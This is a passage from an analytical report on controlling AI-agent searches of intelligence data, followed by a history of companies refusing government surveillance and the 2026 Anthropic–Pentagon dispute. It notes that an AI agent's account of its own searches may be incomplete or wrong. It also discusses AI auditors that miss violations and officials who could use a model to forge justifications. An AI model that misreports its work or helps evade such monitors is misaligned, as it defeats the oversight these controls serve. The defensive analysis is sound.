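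A cap would limit how many people one request can cover. The database might stop after 20 people and require approval to continue. The cap should count everyone whose messages the model reads, because an agent might read thousands of people's messages to name three organisers. It should also apply to the combined total of requests from the same case, or officials could split a large search into small ones.

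Some large searches are legitimate, such as the board's example of an analyst who checks fifty phone numbers found in a terrorist's phone on a foreign battlefield. The FBI's rule for batch jobs suggests that an agency can allow such searches and still control them. Lawyers must approve every batch, yet the number of queries run in batches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025, with few violations.

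### Recording what the model read

From 2021 to 2023, FBI staff could run a query about an American and look at the metadata it returned without giving a reason. They had to write one only before opening the messages. An AI agent reads the results as soon as they arrive, without that pause, so the database has to require a reason and start the log before it returns anything. The database should also write the log itself, because the agent's account of its steps may be incomplete or wrong.

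A useful log would contain:

- the official's name, request and stated purpose
- the model's version and instructions
- every search the agent wrote
- an identifier for every record the database returned
- the results the official opened.

An auditor could see from this that the agent had read Ruth's email, even if the report never mentioned her. The auditor could also check whether each claim in the report is based on a message the agent retrieved.

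Logging searches is not enough, because staff can also read messages without searching. Justice Department officials told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board of anecdotal evidence that FBI staff may be reading through Section 702 messages by hand instead of running queries. The log also has to outlast the system that produced it. When the board asked how the 2021 default had affected searches about foreigners, the FBI had no answer because it had shut down a critical system, lost staff and could not reconstruct the data.

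Penalties also depend on the log. The FBI immediately suspends the access of staff involved in an improper query, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers*. To do the same with AI searches, the bureau would have to trace each search to the official who started it.

The drawback of a complete log is that it lists the people whose messages the government has read and the reasons for reading them. An agency would need to encrypt the log and restrict who can search it.

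### Making changes to a log visible

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint.

The toy rule in the example below multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of records the agent read, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from zero. Someone later changes the second entry from 340 records to 3 to hide a large search.

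| Entry | Records read | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 012 | 012 |
| 2 | 340, changed to 3 | 424 | 087 |
| 3 | 5 | 973 | 614 |

An outsider who had kept the number 973 would know, without seeing any of the log's contents, that someone had altered it. The toy rule is easy to cheat because 1,340 records would give the same digits as 340. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

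The chain is useful only if someone outside the agency holds a recent fingerprint, because an administrator who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. An agency could send a fingerprint to the FISA court every day. The chain also cannot reveal a search that nobody logged. It would have exposed an official who edited the FBI's records of its burglaries, but the FBI kept those records out of its normal files. It would not have helped with the participants filter either, because the filter created no log entries.

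### Approval by a second person

At least three people now review each query that the FBI labels as about a US person. An FBI supervisor or lawyer approves it beforehand, and an FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer examine it afterwards. It would be hard to review every search an AI agent writes this way. If each of the FBI's 7,413 query terms in 2025 had been a request to an AI agent that ran 200 searches, there would have been nearly 1.5 million searches and 4.4 million reviews. Officials already worry that frequent audits deter lawful queries.

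Under a more practical rule, a lawyer would approve the request, the data it may use and the number of people it may reach. The database would then enforce those terms on every search, and auditors would examine a sample. The sampling has a precedent from 2025, when the FISA court approved collection on drug trafficking and ordered the government to send it random samples of queries, with the written justifications and the results. This lets judges see some searches for themselves, though they still depend on the government to draw the sample honestly.

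### Sealed records and provable totals

Cryptography can let outsiders check secret surveillance without seeing it. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposed that officials prove their recorded actions are consistent with a secret court ruling. The public could then confirm that an agency had followed the ruling, but could not judge whether the ruling was right.

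Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, built a fuller system for criminal investigations. American judges often seal the orders that make technology companies hand over users' data, and courts forget to unseal many of them. Judge Stephen Smith had suggested publishing a cover sheet for each order. Their system replaces the sheet with a public ledger that people can add to but not edit.

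The entries on the ledger are "commitments", which work like sealed envelopes. A commitment reveals nothing about the document inside, but its creator can later open it and prove that the document has not changed. The system works in four steps:

1. A judge issues an order and posts a commitment to it, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The law enforcement agency sends its request to the company. It posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the request matches a judge's order without revealing either.
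3. The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof that it stayed within the order.
4. At intervals, the courts jointly calculate totals, such as the number of orders sent to Google, without telling each other their own figures.

The joint calculation relies on splitting numbers into random-looking shares. Suppose one judge has issued 7 orders and another has issued 4. The first judge splits 7 into 52, −30 and −15 and sends one share to each of three servers. The second does the same with 4, splitting it into −11, 40 and −25. Each server adds the two shares it received, giving 41, 10 and −40, which add up to the total of 11 orders. No server learns either judge's number. The actual design uses twelve servers, one for each regional federal appeals court, and keeps the figures secret as long as at least one server is uncompromised.

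The system was fast enough for the roughly 900 federal judges. It added up figures from 1,000 simulated judges in under 20 seconds. Counting how many judges exceeded a threshold took much longer, tens of minutes for a few hundred judges. An agency needed between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create a proof, and checking one took at most about a third of a second. These tests ran on one computer with random data, so they show that the calculations are feasible but not that courts could run the system reliably.

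The main weakness is that no technology can force people to record what they really did. A dishonest agency risks exposure because the company sees its request and could tell the judge. But if the agency and the company cooperate, they can post nothing, or post false records that match. Frankle and colleagues say the trial judge should guard against this by checking the ledger when prosecutors present the evidence. Intelligence seldom reaches a trial, so this check would rarely work for Section 702. An AI search of data the agency already holds is even harder to check, because no company has to respond to a request, so there is no outside witness.

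Later researchers tried to make the record unavoidable. In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021), Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer looked for ways to give police access to encrypted messages without allowing secret misuse. Kaptchuk explains in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* that the aim is for the mathematics to make the master key useless unless the warrant complies with the rules and an audit trail exists.

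*Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) analyses a related method called transparent decryption, in which several trustees each hold part of a key and use it only after they see the request in a log. If the FISA court held one part of the key to Americans' messages, an agency could not decrypt them without leaving a record. But a model has to process the messages, or embeddings made from them, to search by meaning, so the agency would have to decrypt the whole collection. The log would then record a single decryption of everything, without showing which few messages mattered. The method also would not stop the agency from keeping a copy of the decrypted collection.

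None of these designs appears to be in use at the FISA court or an intelligence agency. Judge Smith called the ledger a "proof of concept" and hoped court administrators would adopt it, according to MIT CSAIL (2018), the laboratory where the team worked. Six years later, *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024), a study of one type of FBI demand for records, still described such mechanisms as new ideas that Congress might write into law.

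### Counting Americans without identifying them

In 2017 the Director of National Intelligence said it was "infeasible" to estimate how many Americans' messages the agencies collect under Section 702, because analysts would have to investigate who each person was, which would further invade their privacy. He said he would welcome advice from anyone who knew how to do it.

Kulshrestha and Mayer proposed a method for comparing two sets of records. The agencies know which addresses appear in the messages they have collected, and email companies know which of their users are in the United States. The two sides encrypt their lists and count the addresses that appear on both, without the agencies learning where anyone is or the companies learning whose messages the agencies hold.

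In a test with four participants and about four million entries in each list, the calculation took about 24 minutes and missed about 8 per cent of the matches. With lists of one million, a larger data table cut the misses from 8 to 4 per cent but nearly doubled the running time. An undercount of that size would matter little when nobody knows whether the true figure is in the thousands or the millions. But the method counts people by location, so it would leave out Americans abroad and include foreign visitors.

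The obstacles are mainly legal and political. Intelligence officials told the researchers they might not take part without clear direction from Congress, and people in the technology industry worried about lawsuits. The researchers recommended that Congress set up a pilot programme that gives the companies some legal protection.

The same method could count the people in the United States affected by AI searches. An agency would enter the addresses from every message a model had read, and Congress would get the count without anyone having to work out who was American.

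### What private search and differential privacy protect

Private search techniques limit what each side of a search learns. One of them, private set intersection, finds the entries that two or more lists share and reveals nothing else. Suppose police want to know which phones were near all three robberies in a series. They could learn the few numbers that appear on all three lists of nearby phones without seeing the thousands of others.

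Private set intersection protects bystanders but not the people the search is designed to find. It would work just as well to list everyone who attended three protests, so someone still has to decide whether the search is lawful. It is also built to match exact items, such as phone numbers, and does not help when a model has to read messages for their meaning.

Other kinds of private search hide the query from whoever holds the data. An agency might want this so that a data broker could not learn whom it was investigating. But the broker would then be unable to tell an overseer what the agency had searched for, so the agency would need to keep a log that the overseer could read.

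Differential privacy protects individuals in published statistics by adding random noise. Its strength depends on a number, ε (epsilon). Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 if ε is 0.1. At that setting, if each person adds at most one to a count, the standard method would shift the count up or down by about 10 on average. That would hardly affect a national total of 7,000 Americans, but it would make a field office's total of 3 meaningless.

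Kulshrestha and Mayer show how to add such noise to their counts, which would let an agency publish more detailed figures without revealing whether a particular person was counted. The noise can't protect Ruth from an official who asks an agent about the protest, because that request is meant to single people out, and enough noise to hide them would make the answer useless.

### Using AI to audit the searches

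AI agents could produce far more log entries than people can read, so agencies will probably need software to check the logs. The NSA's existing system combines machine learning with human review. No one appears to have published measurements of how often that system is wrong, or of how well any frontier model audits intelligence searches.

Justice Department lawyers audited 9,089 FBI queries in the 2024 law's first year and found that 127 broke the rules. Suppose a model had screened those queries first, catching 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the proper queries. It would have caught about 114 violations and raised about 450 false alarms. Lawyers would have had to read about 560 queries instead of 9,089, and about one in five would have been a real violation. The error rates are invented, but the example shows that even a fairly inaccurate model could save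 lawyers a lot of work. Software that screens the whole population for terrorists raises far more false alarms for each real case, because real cases are so rare.

The 13 violations that the model missed could be the worst ones. Typing errors and overly broad searches are easy to recognise, and software could also spot a cluster of mistakes by one person. Between December 2023 and May 2024, for example, 5.29 per cent of the FBI queries that auditors reviewed broke the rules, but the figure would have been 1.61 per cent without the errors of one analyst who had misunderstood the procedures. An official who invents a plausible foreign connection is much harder to detect, and could have another model write the explanation. An auditing model should therefore compare the explanation with the records the agent read, and people should check a random sample of the queries it passes.

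The Justice Department could measure such a system's error rates before relying on it. It could run a model on the 9,089 queries its lawyers have already judged, then add invented violations of the kind officials would try to hide. The agency should not use the same model to search and to audit, since the model might repeat its own mistakes.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes a way for outsiders to trust an audit of private material. An auditor runs inside protected computer hardware and issues a public certificate of the result. In formal checks, the design resisted forged and repeated messages. But those checks covered only how the certificate is produced, not whether the auditor's judgement is correct.

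### Who reads the records and who can turn the controls off

The agency that runs the database could switch off most of these controls unless a law or a court order forbids it.

| Control | Who could read its records | Who could switch it off | Public evidence of use in intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by purpose | Agency auditors, and the Justice Department for Section 702 | The agency, but only with the FISA court's approval for Section 702 | Yes, for whole collections |
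| Separate storage of Americans' messages | Agency auditors | The agency | None, though FBI searches leave out Section 702 data by default |
| Cap on people per request | Agency auditors | The agency | Only a related rule, lawyers' approval of FBI batch jobs |
| Log of an AI agent's searches and reading | Agency auditors, and outsiders if the law gives them access | The agency | None for AI agents; the FBI logs its staff's queries |
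| Hash chain | Outsiders see only the fingerprints | The agency, but the fingerprints would stop arriving | None |
| Second person's approval | FBI and Justice Department auditors | Congress, for FBI queries about Americans | Yes, at the FBI and the NSA |
| Public ledger of sealed records | Anyone can check the proofs, but not read the documents | Any participant, by not posting | None |
| Private count of Americans | The public sees the total | Any participant, by refusing to take part | None, though its designers had Section 702 in mind |
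| AI auditing | The agency's compliance staff | The agency | Yes, machine learning with human review at the NSA |

Controls on Section 702 data are the hardest to remove, because Congress wrote some of them into law and the FISA court approves the procedures every year. An agency could usually change its own settings for bought data and for communications collected under Executive Order 12333. It could also copy the data to another system without controls and connect the AI agent there, so the rules would have to cover every copy.

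Few outside bodies can read the logs. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can examine classified logs, but it has only one member. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology dismissed its 2026 report on Section 702 as the work of that member rather than of an independent board, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The intelligence committees of Congress and the FISA court are better placed to receive the logs' daily fingerprints, since the president cannot remove their members. They would know by the next day if an agency turned off its logging, but they would still need the power to demand an explanation.

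## Have private companies ever limited government surveillance?

The president cannot dismiss the managers of a company that carries people's messages or sells the software to search them, so such a company could in principle refuse to take part in surveillance that official overseers have failed to stop. American companies have had many chances to refuse since 1945, but they have mostly cooperated.

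When a company refused, the effect depended largely on whether it held the data or only sold a tool. An agency usually has to get data from whoever holds it, but it can ask a court to force that company to comply. It has fewer ways to force a company to sell it a tool, but it can often buy a similar one from a competitor.

### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, military censors screened all international telegrams. In August 1945 the Army sent two officers to New York to ask the main cable companies to keep providing foreign governments' messages. An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused", according to the Church Committee. Western Union agreed, so the officers went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT's president gave in, provided that the Attorney General found the arrangement legal. RCA set a similar condition.

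The companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part, because the Communications Act of 1934 barred telegraph companies from disclosing messages. Copying began within weeks anyway, and the committee found no record that the Attorney General had given the opinion. In 1947 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, told the companies that he spoke for President Truman. He promised them "no criminal liability and no public exposure" while that administration lasted, as the Church Committee (1975) put it. Forrestal tried to have the law changed in 1948, but his department backed away from a debate on the Senate floor. His successor repeated the assurances in 1949, and the companies apparently never asked for them again.

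At first, government staff sorted the telegrams by hand and picked out foreign messages. By 1964 RCA was supplying magnetic tapes that the NSA could search electronically, which let it look for Americans on its watch lists. The NSA did not tell the companies about this, and they never asked what it did with the tapes. The committee could not establish how many telegrams the NSA read in total, but in the last two or three years of the program, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 a month.

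One company, Western Union International, began asking questions in 1968, after a vice president found a microfilm machine in the transmission room. The NSA courier who used it said he worked for the Defense Department and did not know what the film was for. The company kept giving the NSA telegrams addressed to one foreign country until 1972, when its officials discovered the arrangement again and stopped it.

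The Secretary of Defense ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975. The NSA said that the program was producing little of value and that the risk of exposure had grown. A later U.S. Senate report credited congressional investigations with ending it, but the Church Committee had barely begun asking about SHAMROCK in May and did not make it public until November. The prospect of exposure may still have influenced the decision.

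Snider, who investigated the NSA for the Church Committee and later became the CIA's inspector general, wanted to keep the companies' names secret. In *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, he explains that they had acted out of patriotism and that naming them might discourage others from helping. The committee's chief counsel replied that the companies had a duty to protect their customers' privacy. The committee named them, and customers sued. Snider found that companies continued to cooperate, but with written agreements and more lawyers involved.

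### The telephone companies after 2001

Much of what is known about the companies' part in Stellar Wind, President Bush's warrantless surveillance programme, comes from a 2009 draft report by the NSA's inspector general. It became public in June 2013, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) posted it as *Draft NSA IG Report* (2013). The draft identifies companies only by letter. Companies A and B contacted the NSA soon after the September 11 attacks to ask how they could help. In October, after Bush signed the order authorising the programme, A, B and C agreed within days to take part.

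The NSA told companies that participation was voluntary, and some limited their help or declined. Company D gave minimal help. Company F's chief executive agreed, but the company stayed out because it feared lawsuits. When Company G's general counsel wanted to consult an outside lawyer, the NSA dropped the request rather than let another person know about the programme.

The three main participating companies received a new letter each time Bush renewed the order. Earlier letters said that the Attorney General had approved the programme. The March 2004 letter named the president's own counsel instead. This was a visible sign of the Justice Department's revolt, but none of the three companies pulled out.

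Press reports in December 2005 had more effect, prompting one company to ask for a court order. This led to the phone records order of May 2006, which gave the NSA essentially the same access as before. The order protected the company legally without giving its customers any more privacy.

By October 2007 customers had filed more than forty lawsuits, seeking hundreds of billions of dollars in total. The companies could not easily defend themselves because the government treated whether they had helped as a state secret. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007) recommended immunity, arguing that the companies had relied in good faith on written assurances and might refuse future lawful requests if courts punished them.

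Opponents thought immunity would give companies less reason to refuse next time. U.S. Senator Christopher Dodd proposed removing it from the bill, but his amendment failed by 67 votes to 31. The final law, which Congress passed in July 2008, protected the companies, and a federal judge dismissed the main lawsuits against them in 2009.

The law already protected a company that had a court order or a certificate from the Attorney General stating that no warrant was required. The first such certificate mentioned in the NSA draft dates from January 2006, more than four years after the programme began, which weakens the committee's case that the companies acted in good faith. The committee wrote that companies have an "unparalleled ability" to insist on the proper documents and called the immunity a one-time response, but companies had now seen Congress excuse them for not insisting.

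### Did Qwest refuse?

In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that Qwest, a phone company in the western United States, had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive until 2002, said Nacchio had refused because the NSA had no warrant and did not want to seek one.

Nacchio was convicted of insider trading in 2007. In court papers that became public that October, he claimed that the NSA had first approached Qwest in February 2001, before the attacks, and had withheld valuable contracts after he refused. The trial judge kept the classified evidence out of the case, and no court has found that the government retaliated.

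The NSA draft complicates his account. It describes a "Company E" that the agency asked for call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, where Qwest was the local phone company. Company E's chief executive agreed to the request in February 2002, but its general counsel decided against it after further talks in 2003. Company E may have been Qwest, though the draft does not name it. If so, Nacchio accepted at least one NSA request, and the lasting refusal came after he left. Either way, the NSA kept receiving bulk call records from Companies A and B.

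### Yahoo's secret challenge

In November 2007 the government served Yahoo with directives under the Protect America Act, the forerunner of Section 702, to help monitor people believed to be abroad. Yahoo could contest the directives, and it refused to comply without a court order. In a letter attached to the *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (2014), its lawyer argued that the surveillance could violate the Fourth Amendment rights of Americans who travelled abroad or wrote to people there. The lawyer also pointed to the lawsuits against the phone companies. The law's promise of immunity was due to expire in February 2008, while the directives could last a year.

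The FISA court ruled against Yahoo on 25 April 2008. Yahoo still refused to comply while it asked for the order to be delayed during its appeal. In May the government asked the court to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, according to the Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014). The NZ Herald calculated that the total would have reached about $7.2 billion after twelve weeks, equal to Yahoo's revenue for the year. The Justice Department later said it had sought penalties only because Yahoo was defying a court order. The court refused the delay on 9 May, and Yahoo filed a report on its compliance five days later.

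In August an appeals court held that Yahoo could argue for its customers' Fourth Amendment rights, but rejected its argument, according to ODNI (2014). Letting Yahoo argue for them mattered because customers cannot challenge secret surveillance they do not know about. But the government gained a precedent. The ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine to get Yahoo to turn over* reported that the government, with the court's permission, showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply.

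Yahoo's customers learned little of this until the government released about 1,500 pages in September 2014. Yahoo's general counsel then said the company had resisted "unconstitutional and overbroad surveillance" (Feeney, 2014, *Yahoo faced huge fines for ignoring government data demands*). Its resistance had delayed the surveillance by about six months.

### Apple and the locked iPhone

In 2016, Apple and the FBI had a public dispute over a single phone. It was the work phone of Syed Rizwan Farook, who with his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant and the consent of Farook's employer, which owned the phone, and Apple had already handed over data from its own servers. But Apple did not have the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

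On 16 February a magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection. Apple refused and challenged the order. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, argued in an open letter that the same software could unlock other phones and that the government could later demand surveillance tools. The FBI replied that it wanted help with one phone in a terrorism case.

The government postponed the court hearing the day before it was due because an outside company had offered another way to open the phone. A week later it said this had worked, and it dropped the case. Apple avoided writing the software, but the FBI still got into the phone, and no higher court decided whether the government could have forced Apple to help. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that one FBI unit had asked outside suppliers for help only shortly before the government went to court.

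### When a supplier withdraws a tool

After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, protests against police racism put pressure on companies that sold face recognition. Researchers had already found that several companies' systems made more mistakes on women with darker skin. In four days in June:

- IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition.
- Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition face-matching tool for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely.
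- Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was a national law to govern it.

None of the three companies acted because it had found a customer breaking its rules. In February of that year, Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, had said he did not think the company knew how many police departments used the tool.

A sheriff's office in Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, stopped using Rekognition. But police could still buy from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, and ICE signed a contract with Clearview in August 2020. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that six federal agencies had used face recognition on images from the unrest after George Floyd's death. The companies' limits kept their own products out of some police work, but there is little sign that they reduced police use of face recognition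 overall.

Microsoft made its 2025 decision in response to reports that August by the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's cloud servers. Some Microsoft employees were already protesting against its work for the Israeli military. A review the company announced in May had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's products to harm people, though the company acknowledged that it could not see everything its customers did.

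Microsoft then ordered a second review. It said it had not looked at the customer's data and had relied on its own business records, which supported parts of the reporting. On 25 September it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to the unit, citing its ban on mass surveillance of civilians, but kept other contracts with the Israeli military. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data off Microsoft's servers soon after the August story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, Microsoft's decision probably did not end the surveillance.

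### When has refusal worked?

The public record probably misses some refusals. Those by Companies F and G, for example, became public only through a leaked draft. Among the known cases, refusal was most effective when the company knew what the agency wanted, had legal grounds to object, was hard to replace and could speak publicly.

| Case | Did the company know the use? | Legal grounds to refuse | Could the agency go elsewhere? | Public at the time? |
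|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | Not once the NSA began searching for Americans | Strong, but the companies did not use them | Not easily | No |
| Phone companies after 2001 | In outline | Strong without a court order or certificate | Yes, if only some refused | Not until 2005 |
| Yahoo | In outline | It could challenge the directives, but lost | Not easily | No |
| Apple | Yes | It could challenge the order | Yes | Yes |
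| Face recognition | Only in general | It could choose its customers | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft in 2025 | Only after press reports | It could enforce its terms of use | Reportedly yes | Yes, after the press reports |

A company can object only to a use it knows about. The cable companies could have asked the NSA what it was doing with the telegrams. It is harder for a cloud company to find out how its service is being used, because the privacy it promises to attract customers also prevents it from checking what they store.

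Federal law generally bars email and internet companies from giving customers' data to law enforcement without a warrant or court order, as Hamadanchy told Congress. A company that holds such data can therefore demand one of these and, since Yahoo's case, argue for its customers' rights, but it must comply if it loses. To limit surveillance, a company that sells a tool relies mainly on its contract and its freedom to choose customers.

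A company's refusal is more likely to limit surveillance when the government has few other suppliers. In 1945, the Army could not easily have replaced the three cable companies if all of them had refused, so ITT's brief refusal could have mattered. Army officers overcame it by telling ITT that the other two would agree. By contrast, police who lost access to Amazon's software had several other suppliers.

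Apple could publicly ask customers, other companies and Congress for support, while Yahoo had to fight in secret. Press reports also pushed one phone company to demand a court order in 2006 and led Microsoft to reexamine its dealings with Unit 8200. Publicity makes it riskier for a company to cooperate quietly, but an agency can still turn to a supplier that cares less about its reputation.

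## What happened when Anthropic refused surveillance uses in 2026?

Anthropic sold the Pentagon a tool and held none of the data, so it could limit surveillance only by setting terms for its product. In February 2026 the Pentagon told the company to drop those terms. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its models. The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. It relies mostly on facts that neither side contests.

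### The contract and its two prohibitions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support top secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

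The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Software in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything.

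### From "any lawful use" to the ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary.

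On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

A military operation had meanwhile made the Pentagon more suspicious of Anthropic. On 3 January, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and press reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role. Michael later wrote that this gave the Pentagon serious reason to fear that Anthropic might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon took action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

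Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that the threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

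Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### Who should set the limits?

Anthropic's main argument on surveillance was that the law lags behind the technology. The government can lawfully obtain many separate records about a person, and AI can assemble them into a full profile. Amodei also told Michael that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

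The second argument is about reliability, which a developer is well placed to judge. In a January email, Amodei said that all the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and that Anthropic was not second-guessing military operations. But the company also said in court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its objection was partly moral.

The Pentagon said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the Pentagon carried out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". As an example, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a prohibition. Lin found no evidence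 that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. But if Michael's account is accurate, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because a commander under attack may not have time to call a supplier.

Joel Thayer made the case for democratic control in a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike a president, Anthropic cannot be voted out, and it could also abandon its limits whenever they became too expensive.

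This argument is more convincing for weapons than for surveillance. Officials who want to profile a population usually have time to consult someone first. Pentagon lawyers are also the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret, so voters may never learn what was approved.

"Veto" also overstates Anthropic's power. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another company. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers to choose from. But the Pentagon did depend on Claude in the short term, and Hegseth allowed up to six months to replace it.

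### The president's order and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the 5 p.m. deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it, even on work unrelated to defence. The government later conceded that no law authorised this ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

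Civilian agencies complied within days. The Treasury stopped using Claude, Veterans Affairs suspended access, and Homeland Security officials gave instructions to block it. On 3 March, Hegseth formalized the designation under two laws. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic warned that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year, including at least half its income from defence-related customers.

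The government kept some ties with Anthropic. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news reports indicated that the NSA had begun deploying it. The NSA, one of the agencies best equipped for surveillance, is part of the Pentagon, so it was apparently adopting a model from a company that its own department had labelled a risk. Lin noted that the government gave no evidence to explain this.

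### Why there were two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress allows designations under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 to be challenged only in the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenge to the other designation, made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and to the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted.

In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. In Washington, the appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an armed conflict. The final rulings split the same way, for Anthropic in San Francisco and against it in Washington.

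| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
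| Was the lack of advance notice a reason to overturn the action? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, 2 to 1 |

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin read Section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage. Congress passed it out of concern about attacks on military systems, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". A company that openly insisted on a contract term did not fit that description.

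Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government offered nothing to rebut this, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company.

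Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. According to Michael's memo, the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two prohibitions had been in place for two years without the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public.

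The ruling blocked Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Some conservatives also criticised the government's conduct. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) said the case showed the harm officials do when they make flimsy security allegations against businesses.

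### The appeals court's reading of "manipulate"

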